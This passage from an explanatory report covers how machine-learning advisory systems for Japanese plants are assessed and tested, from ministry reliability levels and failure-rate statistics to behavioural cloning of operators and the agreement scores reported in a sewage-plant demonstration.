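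The Association also describes a mode in which the software approves fuelling by itself under set conditions, such as good light, and otherwise hands over to staff. It puts this mode in the middle column and again arrives at 0.2, where the ministries' table has an asterisk. The Association records that no full safety assessment was necessary and refers to a safety mechanism that lowers the level by one step, but the ministries allow that reduction only when no asterisk applies. An industry can therefore judge its own case leniently even when the procedure has a clear table.

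Other equipment can lower the required level in two ways. If an independent interlock reliably prevents the injury, the plant can use a lower row of the table. The level also drops by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if a separate mechanism constantly monitors the software's output and limits or overrides bad values. In both cases the plant must use established safety methods to show that the equipment is reliable enough. The table does not lower the level when harm is unlikely, because the ministries treat every mistake as if its probability were high.

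The full assessment uses safety integrity levels (SILs), grades from 1 to 4 in functional-safety standards for how reliably a safety function must work. If the assessment assigns the machine-learning component no SIL, an asterisk becomes level 0.2. If it assigns SIL 1, the component must meet level 1. The ministries prohibit giving machine learning a function of SIL 2 or higher, so a plant that needs such a function must redesign the system so that other equipment performs it. They based this prohibition on international discussion as it stood in March 2021 and said they would update it. They also warn that meeting level 1 does not qualify a component for use as SIL 1, which requires conformity with the international standard IEC 61508.

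These levels determine how thorough the developers must be and are not accuracy figures. Level 0.1 requires the lowest of three grades of internal quality, 0.2 the middle one and 1 the highest. At the lowest grade, for instance, developers investigate and record the causes of major quality risks. At the middle grade, they must also analyse, with some engineering completeness, how those risks would affect the whole system.

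The requirements for the lowest grade can be quite loose. In the Liaison Council's worked example of an early-warning system at level 0.1, developers' data must cover normal operation exhaustively but need not include actual abnormalities. This is understandable, since a well-run plant has few abnormalities to learn from. But without such data, nobody can measure how many the system misses, even though the example's main aim for risk avoidance is to miss as few as possible.

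### Targets that wait for a proof of concept

The ministries let developers define the external quality without percentages at first, saying only that the false-negative rate should be as low as possible. The plant owner and the vendor can agree on figures after a proof of concept (a small trial of whether the idea works) has shown what accuracy is achievable with the data and the model.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a Yokogawa system that predicts the thickness of pipe walls. Overestimating the thickness could hide a dangerous pipe, so that error comes under risk avoidance. Underestimating it only causes unnecessary maintenance, so that error comes under performance. The separation is sensible, but the target for both errors is to keep them "within certain limits",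 without a figure. For a Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC system that grades corrosion in photographs, and for a fault-warning system from Chiyoda and Seibu Oil, the aim is to "minimize" false negatives, which sets no level at which a system would fail. The companies may well have figures that they did not publish.

There are good reasons to wait before setting an accuracy requirement. Before a project starts, nobody knows how well a model will do with a particular plant's data. The ministries observe that plant owners are used to aiming for complete safety and tend to demand 100% accuracy, which can stall useful projects because machine learning cannot deliver it even in principle. They would rather owners combine an imperfect model with interlocks, output limits and human checks. Keeping performance requirements flexible does little harm. If an energy-saving tool saves 3% when its developers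 had hoped for 6%, the plant can still decide that 3% is worth the price.

For risk avoidance, waiting to set the target could mean fitting it to what the model can do. A missed leak does the same damage whether or not the model could have caught it. The Liaison Council partly recognises this by allowing developers to set a limit on dangerous misjudgements earlier, when they determine the risk-avoidance level, and to use the failure probability for the relevant SIL as a reference. But it says in a footnote that it expects them to adjust this limit, too, through the proof of concept.

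If the two companies choose their target after the proof of concept, they also need new data to test whether the model meets it. Suppose the proof of concept includes 50 leaks, the model catches 46 of them (92%), and the companies then agree on a target of 90%. The model has already met that target, but with so few leaks, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%, at 95% confidence.

Plant managers can often calculate the minimum accuracy before any model exists. For the pump, the costs of the two errors and the frequency of leaks are enough to work out that a monitor with 95% sensitivity costs more than it saves if its specificity is below about 90.6%. If the plant already has a leak alarm, the monitor must also outperform it. The managers can write down these limits at the start, along with the highest miss rate they would tolerate on safety grounds. If the proof of concept falls short,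 they can give the software a smaller role or add other protection without relaxing the limits. The ministries already require the plant to change the design rather than relax the requirement when an assessment arrives at SIL 2.

Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation proposed a middle course in a draft method (NITE, 2022). The review of a technology without field data relies on the developer's own answers to the ministries' checklist. For a system that has been through field trials, the assessment assumes that its error rate has been measured on plant data.

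### How much testing can prove

If a system fails in a fraction f of the cases in which somebody needs it, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A poor system can pass a short test by luck, so testers calculate the largest f that would still give at least a 5% chance of no failures. This is the 95% upper bound on f, which is about 3/n. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 300 trials without a failure.

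The failure bands for SILs show how quickly the numbers grow. The bands below apply to safety functions that a plant needs only occasionally:

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Failure-free trials to show that the upper limit is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

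These numbers are minimums because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 0.1 then takes about 47 trials. A system that fails 5% of the time, well inside the SIL 1 band, has only a 21% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. Testers who want a good system to pass need to plan a longer test and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

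Only hours with a leak count as trials for measuring the miss rate. If the pump leaks in one of every 1,000 hours, it takes nearly three and a half years to observe 30 leaks and 34 years to observe 300. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because almost every hour counts as a trial. After a month, plant staff know fairly well how often the monitor raises false alarms, but almost nothing about how often it misses a leak, which is the more expensive mistake.

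The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and plant data rarely are. If a leak lasts five hours and the data archive stores a reading every minute, the leak produces 300 records. A model that detects the leak in the first record will probably detect it in the other 299, because the pump, the sensor, the feed and the weather have hardly changed. Counting the records as 300 separate trials would suggest a miss rate below 1%, even though the model has detected only one leak.

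Separate events can be related too. Ten leaks on one pump may all have the same worn shaft behind them, and ten pumps from one manufacturer may share a weakness. A common correction for groups of similar records is

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of records, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between records in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 records from ten leaks, 30 for each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 15%. If the records within each leak are practically identical, there are really only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The correlation is itself hard to estimate from ten leaks, so the safest practice is to count events and not records. Testers should also keep all the records of an event together, in either the training data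 or the test data. Otherwise the model can pass by recognising a leak that it has already seen.

Simulated leaks can supply the missing trials, but they reproduce the simulator's mistakes. If every simulated leak begins with a drop in pressure, 3,000 successful trials don't show how the system handles leaks that begin with vibration. Retraining the model creates a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested different software.

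Ordinary software has a version of this problem. It fails whenever a particular input exposes a fault, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs. The Liaison Council notes that, for this reason, IEC 61508 specifies techniques for software developers to use at each SIL and sets no average failure probability for software. The SIL bands are therefore a useful yardstick for an advisory system, but counting 30 successes does not make the system a SIL 1 function.

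Testers can also choose the cases deliberately. To test AI at filling stations, the Petroleum Association lists scenarios such as a nozzle falling out during fuelling, a customer walking away, and sunlight reflecting off a car window. Some scenarios combine two difficulties, but the Association leaves out combinations of three because they are rare. These tests cover dangerous situations that might not occur in years of normal operation, and they can show that a function is missing or broken. They cannot give a failure rate, because the scenarios are not a random sample of real events. A plant needs both kinds of evidence and should report them separately.

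Accident records have the same limits as test results. The Association chose its severity row partly because, in 491 accidents at filling stations over five years, fuelling itself had caused no deaths or serious injuries, although it had caused two moderate injuries. Even if all 491 accidents were independent, fuelling could still cause death or serious injury in up to about 0.6% of such accidents. People were also approving the fuelling when these accidents happened, so the records are weaker evidence about software that approves it alone.

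### The 70% finding

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon synthesized 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, such as warning systems that are sometimes wrong. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) put the threshold at around 75% and described why people probably do worse below it. They depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but they may not reduce their dependence enough, so they can keep following it even when they would do better to ignore it.

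Later work casts doubt on 70% as a safe minimum. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave its own answer and stated how certain it was. The aid would have been right about 93% of the time if misses and false alarms were equally common. Yet people working with it did little better than the least efficient models of combining two opinions predict, and they made much poorer use of it than pairs of people make of each other. Participants relied too little on a good aid, which is the opposite of the problem in 2007.

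A figure from such experiments also does not apply to a plant where the problem is rare. If the pump monitor had 70% sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 30 leaks in 100,000 hours and raise 29,970 false alarms, so only about one warning in 430 would be true. Responding to every warning would cost about €6.6 million, more than three times the cost of having no monitor.

For other tasks, an aid can be useful with an accuracy well below 70%. Suppose an engineer needs three hours to trace the cause of a gas turbine trip, and an assistant suggests a cause that takes ten minutes to check. If the suggestion is right half the time, the engineer saves 80 minutes on average. This assumes that the engineer drops a wrong suggestion after ten minutes, which the experiments on over-reliance give some reason to doubt.

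## How a model learns what skilled operators cannot put into words

Developers can eventually check a leak monitor's warnings against whether the pump leaked. Many operating decisions have no recorded correct answer, so developers building software to advise on them often train a model on what skilled operators did, even when those operators cannot fully explain their decisions.

### What operators know but do not say

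Tacit knowledge is skill that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. An operator may hear that a pump will soon fail, or see from the foam in a reactor that the feed is too fast, without being able to describe the sign. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained that people know some details only by relying on them while they attend to something else. The operator attends to the pump's condition and uses the separate sounds to judge it. If the operator concentrates on one of the sounds, it loses its meaning.

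In *Skill Assessment AI Technology for Expert Skill Succession*, Sasaki, Koike and colleagues (2024) studied workers who polish metal to a mirror finish. They observe that experts improve their technique unconsciously through experience, which makes the technique hard to identify and pass on.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort to draw it out, but may be keeping secret or may not realise anyone else needs. The air-drying plant operators who ignore a dew-point sensor because it reads high have this kind of knowledge, and an engineer can get it by asking them.

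Somatic tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something physically without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Hearing that a pump is about to fail is probably another example. Collins thinks people can in principle make such knowledge explicit, and for the pump, a microphone and frequency analysis might be enough.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. Cycling in traffic depends on it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Likewise, a camera can measure the height of the foam in a reactor, but whether the foam is too high tonight may depend on what the customer tolerates and how busy the next shift will be. Collins sees no way to make this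 kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he doesn't rule it out.

These kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins points out that they feel the same to the person trying to learn them. So an engineer who gets no clear answer about the foam can't tell whether to ask again, install a camera or leave the judgement to the crew.

A model may still be able to learn from examples what nobody can state. The rules of language are a standard case of collective knowledge, and language models now write fluently without anyone spelling those rules out. But they trained on enormous amounts of text, and a plant may have only a dozen records of an unusual foam.

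### Expert systems and the trouble with rules

In the 1980s, companies tried to preserve operators' skill in expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules. Engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down the rules and asked the expert to correct them. For a reactor that foams, the first interview might produce the rule "if the foam is heavy, cut the feed to 3 tonnes an hour". The program cannot apply this rule until somebody defines "heavy". Later the expert remembers that heavy foam is harmless just after a dose of antifoam, except with one grade of product. Ten yes-or-no conditions like these can combine in 1,024 ways, and no expert has seen them all.

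Researchers called the difficulty of getting rules out of experts the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because computers could apply rules much faster than engineers could collect them. Interviews work well for things nobody had thought to ask about, but badly when an expert recognises something by eye or ear. The expert may then offer a plausible rule that is not the one they use. Engineers also had to revise the rules whenever the plant changed. According to Chemical Processing's *Is AI Actually Ready for Process Troubleshooting?*, expert systems fell out of favour because they were inflexible and took a lot of labour to code and maintain.

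Plant records offered an alternative to interviewing operators. In *Study on Know-how Extraction and Skill Development in Plant Operations*, Kajiwara (2009) applied time-series analysis to cases of trouble in a batch process to recover the unspoken know-how operators had used to handle them.

### Copying recorded actions

Behavioural cloning means training a model to reproduce recorded human actions from the conditions in which people took them. For the foaming reactor, developers would collect thousands of moments from the plant's archive. Each record pairs the instrument readings at that moment, x, with the feed rate that the operator set, a. The model f calculates a feed rate from the readings, using adjustable numbers called parameters, θ. At first its answers are useless. The training program measures how far they are from the operators' settings with a formula called the loss, commonly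 the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ [aᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ)]²

With three invented records, partway through training, the calculation might look like this:

| Temperature | Level | Operator's feed (tonnes/hour) | Model's feed (tonnes/hour) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 60% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| 84 °C | 62% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 88 °C | 65% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.10. The program changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the model on records they kept out of training.

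The loss doesn't measure product quality, so the model copies the operators' habits and mistakes along with their skill. Because the loss is squared error, the model also learns to average the operators' choices when they differ. If half of the operators set 3 tonnes in certain conditions and the other half set 5, the model with the lowest loss recommends 4, which none of them would choose.

NTT Communications, a Japanese telecommunications company, used behavioural cloning for chemical plants in a project with the control-system maker Yokogawa. The two companies first modelled the plant itself. According to an NTT Communications press release of October 2018, they combined models of 16 variables with Yokogawa's control simulator and simulated ten days of production without accumulated prediction errors destabilising the simulation. But NTT Communications' *AI Solution to Assist the Operations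 of Complex Chemical Plants*, which describes the project as of December 2022, says that events inside the reactor were too complex to reproduce from operating data alone. A simulation can evidently stay stable for ten days without being good enough to work out how to run the reactor.

The companies then trained a model on records of operators manually running hard-to-automate processes under different conditions. They compared its output with the operators' actions and found that the two matched "with extremely high accuracy", but they give no figure. They began selling the system in April 2022.

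NTT Communications' *ノンコーディングAI 開発ツール「Node-AI」* (2022) illustrates an arrangement in which the operator sees the process data, the recommended value and the factors that influenced it, then decides and acts. The display can also show how far the recommendation differs from the current set point. NTT Communications expects the displayed factors to give operators confidence and help train young ones. However, these factors explain the model's calculation, and a skilled operator may have acted for quite different reasons. The company also acknowledges that a model that copies human operators can hardly control a plant better than they do.

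### How small errors grow

NTT Communications hopes to move on to automation once the model is accurate enough, and automation would expose a weakness of cloning. Suppose the model sets the reactor's feed slightly too high, and the level rises a little above the range in which skilled operators keep it. The model has seen few examples of this because the operators rarely let it happen. Its next setting is therefore likely to be worse, moving the level further from that range. Statisticians call such a difference between training conditions and conditions in use covariate shift.

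Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the model makes T decisions in a row. In the conditions that skilled operators normally produce, it has a probability ε of making a mistake at each decision. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the plant into such unfamiliar conditions that every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at the first decision then spoils all T of them, a mistake at the next spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is at most

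ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This bound is never more than εT², the form in which it is usually given. If the model sets the feed every five minutes and ε is 0.1%, the bound is about 5 wrong decisions in 100, or in a little over eight hours of operation. Over 200 decisions it is about 20, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the bound. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the model would make on average only 0.1 mistakes in 100 decisions and 0.2 in 200.

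In most plants, a mistake does less damage than in the worst case. If other controllers bring the reactor back to normal within five decisions of any mistake, each mistake spoils at most five decisions, and the expected number of spoiled decisions out of 100 is at most 0.5.

An operator who decides on every recommendation can also keep one error from leading to more. If the operator rejects each mistake, the reactor stays in familiar conditions and the model's error rate stays at 0.1%. If the operator accepts everything, the model is in effect running the plant and the full bound applies. Operators are most likely to accept small errors. A feed rate that is 1% too high looks reasonable each time, but a crew that accepts such settings for three hours can bring the reactor to conditions they would never have chosen. Tests on past records cannot detect this problem, because the operators' own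 decisions produced the conditions in every record.

When a crew follows poor advice and then recovers, its actions supply examples that the training data lacked. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell turned this idea into a training method in which experts give the right action for conditions the model has led to, and developers retrain the model on their answers. Under the method's assumptions, the total error grows roughly in proportion to time.

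*Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration* (Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues at NTT Communications, 2025) uses a simpler correction. It adds proportional control to the cloned action, which means adjusting the action in proportion to the gap between a measurement and its target. Suppose the cloned model would open a reactor's cooling valve to 50%, but the reactor is 3 °C too hot. With a correction of 2 percentage points per degree, the valve opens to 56%. The correction needs no recorded examples, so it still works in conditions that operators never produced.

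Katashima and colleagues demonstrated the problem and tested the correction on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The correction may be harder to apply to real reactors, because a skilled operator sometimes lets the temperature drift on purpose, such as when changing from one product to another. A correction that always pulls the temperature towards the target would then work against the skill the model had copied.

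### Inferring the goal behind the actions

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. People normally write the reward as a formula, such as a point for each tonne of good product minus a penalty for foam. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recorded actions to infer a reward formula that would make those actions good choices. The software can then use the inferred reward to train on a simulator in conditions missing from the records.

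Engineers at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries worked with Chiba University to develop inverse reinforcement learning for industrial plants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Technology Contributing to Imitation and Know-How Visualization* (Nakagawa, Ono and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on manual operations outside the normal routine, which depend heavily on the operator's skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made little progress on these operations, partly because it is hard to write a suitable reward formula. Nakagawa and colleagues used the inverse method to reproduce experts' operations, then visualised what the software had learned in order to infer the experts' know-how.

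Two members of that team later helped to apply the approach to landing an aircraft in a flight simulator. *Aircraft Operation Support by Learning Expert Know-how Based on Instrument Information* (Hazui, Beppu and colleagues, 2024) uses two neural networks. One flies the aircraft, and the other learns to distinguish the first network's flights from an expert's. The first is trained to produce flights that the second mistakes for the expert's, while the second is trained to make fewer mistakes. When the second can no longer distinguish the flights, the first is flying much like the expert, and the training has also produced an estimate of the reward.

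Hazui and colleagues trained the model on a single expert landing. After 207 rounds, which took just over 17 hours, it met the requirements for height and airspeed. It also used the throttle much as the expert did, which an earlier attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to do. It still landed successfully when the researchers changed the wind's strength or starting time. This is a lot to learn from one example, but the model was trained and tested in the same simulator. A plant would need a simulator good enough for the model to practise on, and NTT Communications had turned to copying operators because it could not reproduce its reactor from data.

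The inferred goal may also be wrong. Kitazato and Arai explain in *Estimation of Reward Function Maximizing Learning Efficiency in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward formulas can be consistent with the same behaviour. Even a formula that always gives zero reward fits, because it makes every action equally good. Suppose an operator always cuts the feed when the reactor's level is high. The aim might be to limit foam or to protect a worn pump downstream. Both explanations fit the records until somebody replaces the pump. An operator who had been protecting the pump would then stop cutting the feed, but software that had inferred the foam goal would keep recommending the cut.

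Operators can at least inspect an inferred goal. Hazui and colleagues built a prototype that shows trainee pilots a map of the flight conditions the model rates highly, such as a lower airspeed and pitch than the trainee's. Experts could use a similar map for a reactor to spot an absurd goal, but it might help less with a subtle error, because they would be checking the map against knowledge they had never put into words.

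### Cues that no sensor records

A model can reproduce an operator's recorded actions accurately and still miss part of the skill if the operator relies on cues that were not recorded. Hazui and colleagues note that expert pilots also use the sound of the engine and the acceleration they feel, but the researchers' model received only instrument readings and images. The model worked without the other cues in the simulator, but in a plant a missing cue may be essential.

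Suppose the reactor's records contain 100 hours with the same temperature, level and pressure. In 80 of them, the operator looked through the sight glass, saw little foam and left the feed at 5 tonnes an hour. In the other 20, the operator saw heavy foam and cut the feed to 3 tonnes an hour. If no sensor measures foam, the model cannot distinguish these hours. With the squared-error loss, it recommends the average, 4.6 tonnes an hour, in all of them. That wastes capacity in the 80 hours with little foam and is far too much in the 20 with heavy foam. A model that picks the operators' most common setting would recommend 5 tonnes an hour every time. It would match their setting in 80% of cases but be wrong whenever there was heavy foam. Developers of sewage-plant models have aimed for that same level of agreement.

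More records of the same kind would give the same result. The plant has to record the cue, perhaps with a camera at the sight glass or by asking operators to enter a foam rating. Sasaki and colleagues used camera footage to assess polishing skill for a similar reason. Developers can learn which cues to record by standing beside operators during a shift and noting what they look at, listen to and ask colleagues about.

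Sometimes the model finds a substitute for the missing cue. If operators who see foam usually open the antifoam valve a minute before they cut the feed, the model can predict the cut from the open valve. It then does very well on past records. In use, however, an operator who waits for advice before acting will leave the valve shut, and the model will recommend no change. The model has learned to recognise the operator's reaction to the foam, so it can't help an operator who hasn't noticed the foam.

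### Repeating the last setting

Operators leave most settings alone most of the time. If the archive stores the reactor's feed rate every minute and the operator changes it six times in an eight-hour shift, the setting is the same as a minute earlier in 474 of 480 records. A model that receives the previous setting as an input can repeat it and be right almost 99% of the time, but it will be wrong all six times the operator made a change. Researchers call this the copycat problem. A claim of very high agreement, such as NTT Communications', is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the settings changed.

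On the screen, such a model's recommendations seem to agree with the operator's decisions. When the operator lowers the feed to 4 tonnes, the model recommends 4 tonnes one minute later, and it never recommends a change that the operator has not already made.

Removing the previous feed setting from the inputs may not be enough, because the model can infer it from the measured feed flow. Developers can give more weight to the moments when operators changed something, but then the model may recommend changes too often. They also need examples of operators deciding to leave the feed alone. The archive rarely identifies these decisions, because an operator who studied the reactor and chose to do nothing leaves the same record as one who was occupied with something else.

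### Learning without copying

Other developers train a model by trial and error on a simulator, without using experts' actions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes ENEOS Materials' plant-control model, which learned this way. In December 2024, Mitsui Chemicals and three partners reported a trial of such a system for advising operators. It covers start-ups and changes of production rate, which are difficult to automate and may have left a plant few good records to copy. The software trains on a detailed simulator and can find ways of running the plant that no operator has tried.

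That freedom can make the advice harder to accept. Hazui and colleagues say that people doing the job are reluctant to adopt methods that experts would never have thought of. When such a model recommends something operators would not do, the recommendation may be better, or the simulator used to train the model may be wrong. In the Mitsui system, a simulator running alongside the plant shows operators the expected results of the recommended actions so they can check that the actions are safe. But if this simulator has the same error as the training simulator, its forecast will make the bad advice look safe.

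Learning by trial and error still requires tacit knowledge, because somebody has to write the reward. A formula can easily count tonnes of product and steam. It is much harder to state how much foam is acceptable on a night when the next shift is short-staffed, and if the formula leaves that out, the reward will not train the model to account for it.

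## Checking a model against the experts it learned from

Developers who train a model on skilled operators' decisions usually test it against those operators too. A government-funded demonstration in Japan did this at six sewage plants in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. All six plants reached the acceptance threshold of 80% agreement with skilled operators. However, the scores are hard to compare because the plants counted agreement in different ways. At some plants, a very simple rule might also have reached the threshold.

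### The sewage-plant demonstration

The equipment maker Meidensha and the consultancy NJS carried out the work with the cities of Hiroshima and Funabashi, which were worried about losing their experienced staff. Japan's National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM) commissioned it and published the results as advice to other cities. *Guideline for introducing advanced assistive technology by controlling sewage treatment plant* (Shigemura et al., 2025) describes the system and gives its scores.

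Sewage plants clean water with bacteria that need air, and the right amount is a compromise. Sameshima, Takakura and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Applied Operation Support for a Sewage Treatment Plant*, explain that high phosphorus in the treated water is a reason to cut the air, while high nitrogen is a reason not to. Skilled operators weigh the two and adjust the set point for dissolved oxygen every few days.

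The system links four models. One detects scum and floating clumps of sludge in camera images of the settling tanks. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, estimates how often operators changed a setting in similar conditions and displays the likely reason. A set of decision trees calculates the new value. A forecasting model then predicts nitrogen, phosphorus and acidity one and two days ahead, with and without the change, and the operator decides whether to make it.

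| Plant | Subject of the advice | Test | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 12 settings for air, sludge and chemicals | 263 rounds, May to October 2023 | 97% |
| Funabashi | Coagulant dose on five treatment lines | 4,695 hours per line, June to December 2023 | 95% |
| A | Disinfectant dose | 10 days, November 2023 | 100% |
| B | Switching stirrers on and off | 29 switches, November to December 2023 | 80% for on, 100% for off |
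| C | Daily aeration time | 56 days, October to December 2022 | 80% |
| D | Daily stirring time | 83 days, August to October 2022 | 82% |

Plant C passed with 45 matches in 56 days. One more mismatch would have lowered its agreement rate to 78.6%, and with so few days the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%.

The camera model had to detect at least 90% of abnormal images and wrongly flag at most 10% of normal ones. In Hiroshima, it detected 47 of 50 abnormal images and wrongly flagged 1 of 400 normal ones. In Funabashi, it detected all 50 and wrongly flagged 30 of 1,000. But the developers counted the test as passed if they could find a decision threshold that met both targets, so they may have chosen the threshold using the test images.

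The forecasts passed if their typical error was no more than a fifth of the range between the lowest and highest values. This is an easy test. If the values follow a bell curve, nearly all of them lie within three standard deviations of the average, so a model that always forecasts the average has a typical error of about a sixth of the range and passes. The next-day phosphorus forecast scored 82%, but its typical error of 0.80 milligrams per litre is more than half the Hiroshima plant's target, which Sameshima and colleagues give as 1.5 milligrams per litre.

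### What counted as agreement

In Hiroshima, the system made recommendations twice on each working day and once on each day off that preceded a working day. A recommendation counted as correct if the plant applied it. The consortium's briefing slides of July 2025 accordingly define the agreement rate as the share of cases in which skilled engineers allowed the plant to run on the system's output. This is an application rate rather than an agreement rate, because an engineer may permit a setting they would not have chosen.

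Shigemura and colleagues also publish the stricter figures. Of 3,156 recommendations, 2,852 (90%) matched the skilled operators' own judgement, 207 (7%) differed from it but were acceptable, and 97 (3%) were rejected by the operators. *Demand Survey and Demonstration Experiment of AI Guidance to Support Response Decisions* (2024), a journal paper by Ishii, Matsuhashi and colleagues on the demonstration, gives the agreement as about 90%.

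| Setting in Hiroshima | Matched the operators | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen, line 2 | 74% | 89% |
| Dissolved oxygen, line 3 | 68% | 90% |
| Air flow, lines 4 and 5 | 91% | 99% |
| Sludge returned to the tanks, four lines | 96% | 98% |
| Disinfectant, east and west | 94% | 97% |
| Coagulant, distribution tank | 87% | 99% |
| Coagulant, re-aeration tank | 100% | 100% |

Shigemura and colleagues single out the two oxygen settings as needing careful judgement each time. Neither setting reached 80% on the strict count. There were 151 disagreements between the model's values and the operators' for these settings, and the plant applied the model's value in 96 of them. The two settings account for 55 of the 97 rejections, so the overall 97% comes largely from the other ten settings.

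Counting acceptable alternatives can be reasonable, because several settings may work equally well. At Plant B, workers switch the stirrers by hand when they have time, so a difference of an hour or two matters little in practice, and the developers allowed for it. Only 62% of the recommended times there were within an hour of the actual switch, or close enough on a substitute measure. The problem in Hiroshima is that operators judged whether each recommendation was acceptable after the system had made it, so an operator who approved everything would give any model a score of 100%. An earlier two-week pilot in Hiroshima came close to this. Sameshima and colleagues report that the model matched the skilled engineer in 32 of 40 judgements and was slightly late in the other eight, which the engineer also found reasonable.

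When an operator accepts a recommendation despite disagreeing with it, the strict score can also rise later. If the model recommends lowering the oxygen set point from 0.5 to 0.4 and the operator reluctantly agrees, the next round starts at 0.4. The model then recommends no change, and the operator sees no pressing reason to go back. This can produce a week of agreement on a setting the operator would not have chosen.

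The developers also changed the model's oxygen calculation five times during the test, between 29 May and 30 August 2023, mainly to take better account of the actual air flow. Strict agreement on the two oxygen settings rose to 83% and 81% from 21 August to 20 September, compared with 72% and 66% in the rest of the test. The improvement is plausible, but the better month contains only 48 rounds, and the developers made one of the changes in the middle of it. A new test of the finished version, with no further changes, would show more clearly whether the model had improved. Shigemura and colleagues list revising the target as one option when a model misses it.

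### Agreement when little changes

A model that only repeats the last setting can pass an 80% test if operators make few changes, and in Hiroshima such a model could have come close. Operators kept to the current operation in 1,490 of the 1,789 cases (83%) used to train the forecasting model and in 277 of the 347 cases (just under 80%) used to test it.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

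κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the model and the operators chose independently, each picking every option as often as they actually do. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. If operators leave a setting alone 85% of the time, a model that never recommends a change has a p_o and a p_e of 0.85, so its kappa is 0.

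A more useful model might produce these results in 100 decisions:

| | Operators change the setting | Operators leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends a change | 10 | 5 |
| Model recommends no change | 5 | 80 |

The model agrees with the operators in 90 cases, only five more than the useless model. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The table also shows that the model missed a third of the changes, which matters more to a plant than the agreement rate or kappa.

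Shigemura and colleagues give neither kappa nor the number of changes during the Hiroshima test, but they say operators changed the oxygen settings several times a week. If that means three times in a normal week of 11 rounds, a model that never recommended a change would have agreed with the operators 73% of the time. The model's strict scores were 74% on one line and 68% on the other. If it recommended changes as often as the operators made them, its kappa was about 0.35 and 0.20 respectively, rising to 0.58 and 0.53 in the better month. These are rough estimates, but the plant could easily calculate the real values from its records.

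At Funabashi, the developers compared the model's hourly output with actual operation without applying its recommendations, so operators could not raise the score by following them. The test was also probably harder to pass with a model that never recommended dosing coagulant, because operators there often start dosing in the evening and stop late at night. If dosing lasts six hours a day, such a model would agree with operators 75% of the time, and the reported 95% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86. A simple timer might also have scored well, but nobody reports its score.

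Hourly counting also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. The 5% disagreement at Funabashi amounts to about 1.3 hours a day on each line. The model could have started and stopped about 40 minutes late every day, which would hardly matter, or it could have been right on most days and missed an entire six-hour dose about once every five days. Counting each start and stop as one event would distinguish these cases.

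A model can achieve a high kappa on too few cases or on an easy task, and both problems arise at Plant A. Operators there raised the disinfectant dose three times in ten days, and the model recommended all three increases with no false positives, so kappa is 1. But at 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a model that misses up to 63% of the necessary changes. The task was also simple. The chlorine left in the treated water measured 0.3 milligrams per litre on 26 occasions and 0.2 on three, and the low reading was the main reason for each increase. A rule that raised the dose whenever the reading fell to 0.2 would probably have scored 100% too.

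Testers should calculate kappa for changes (raise, leave or lower), not for the set points themselves. For set points, the model that repeats the last feed rate would have a kappa of about 0.98 if chance agreement were 20%, although it never anticipates a change. Ordinary kappa also counts recommending "raise" when the operator lowers a setting as no worse than recommending "leave". Weighted kappa can penalize the larger error more.

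### From agreement to fitness

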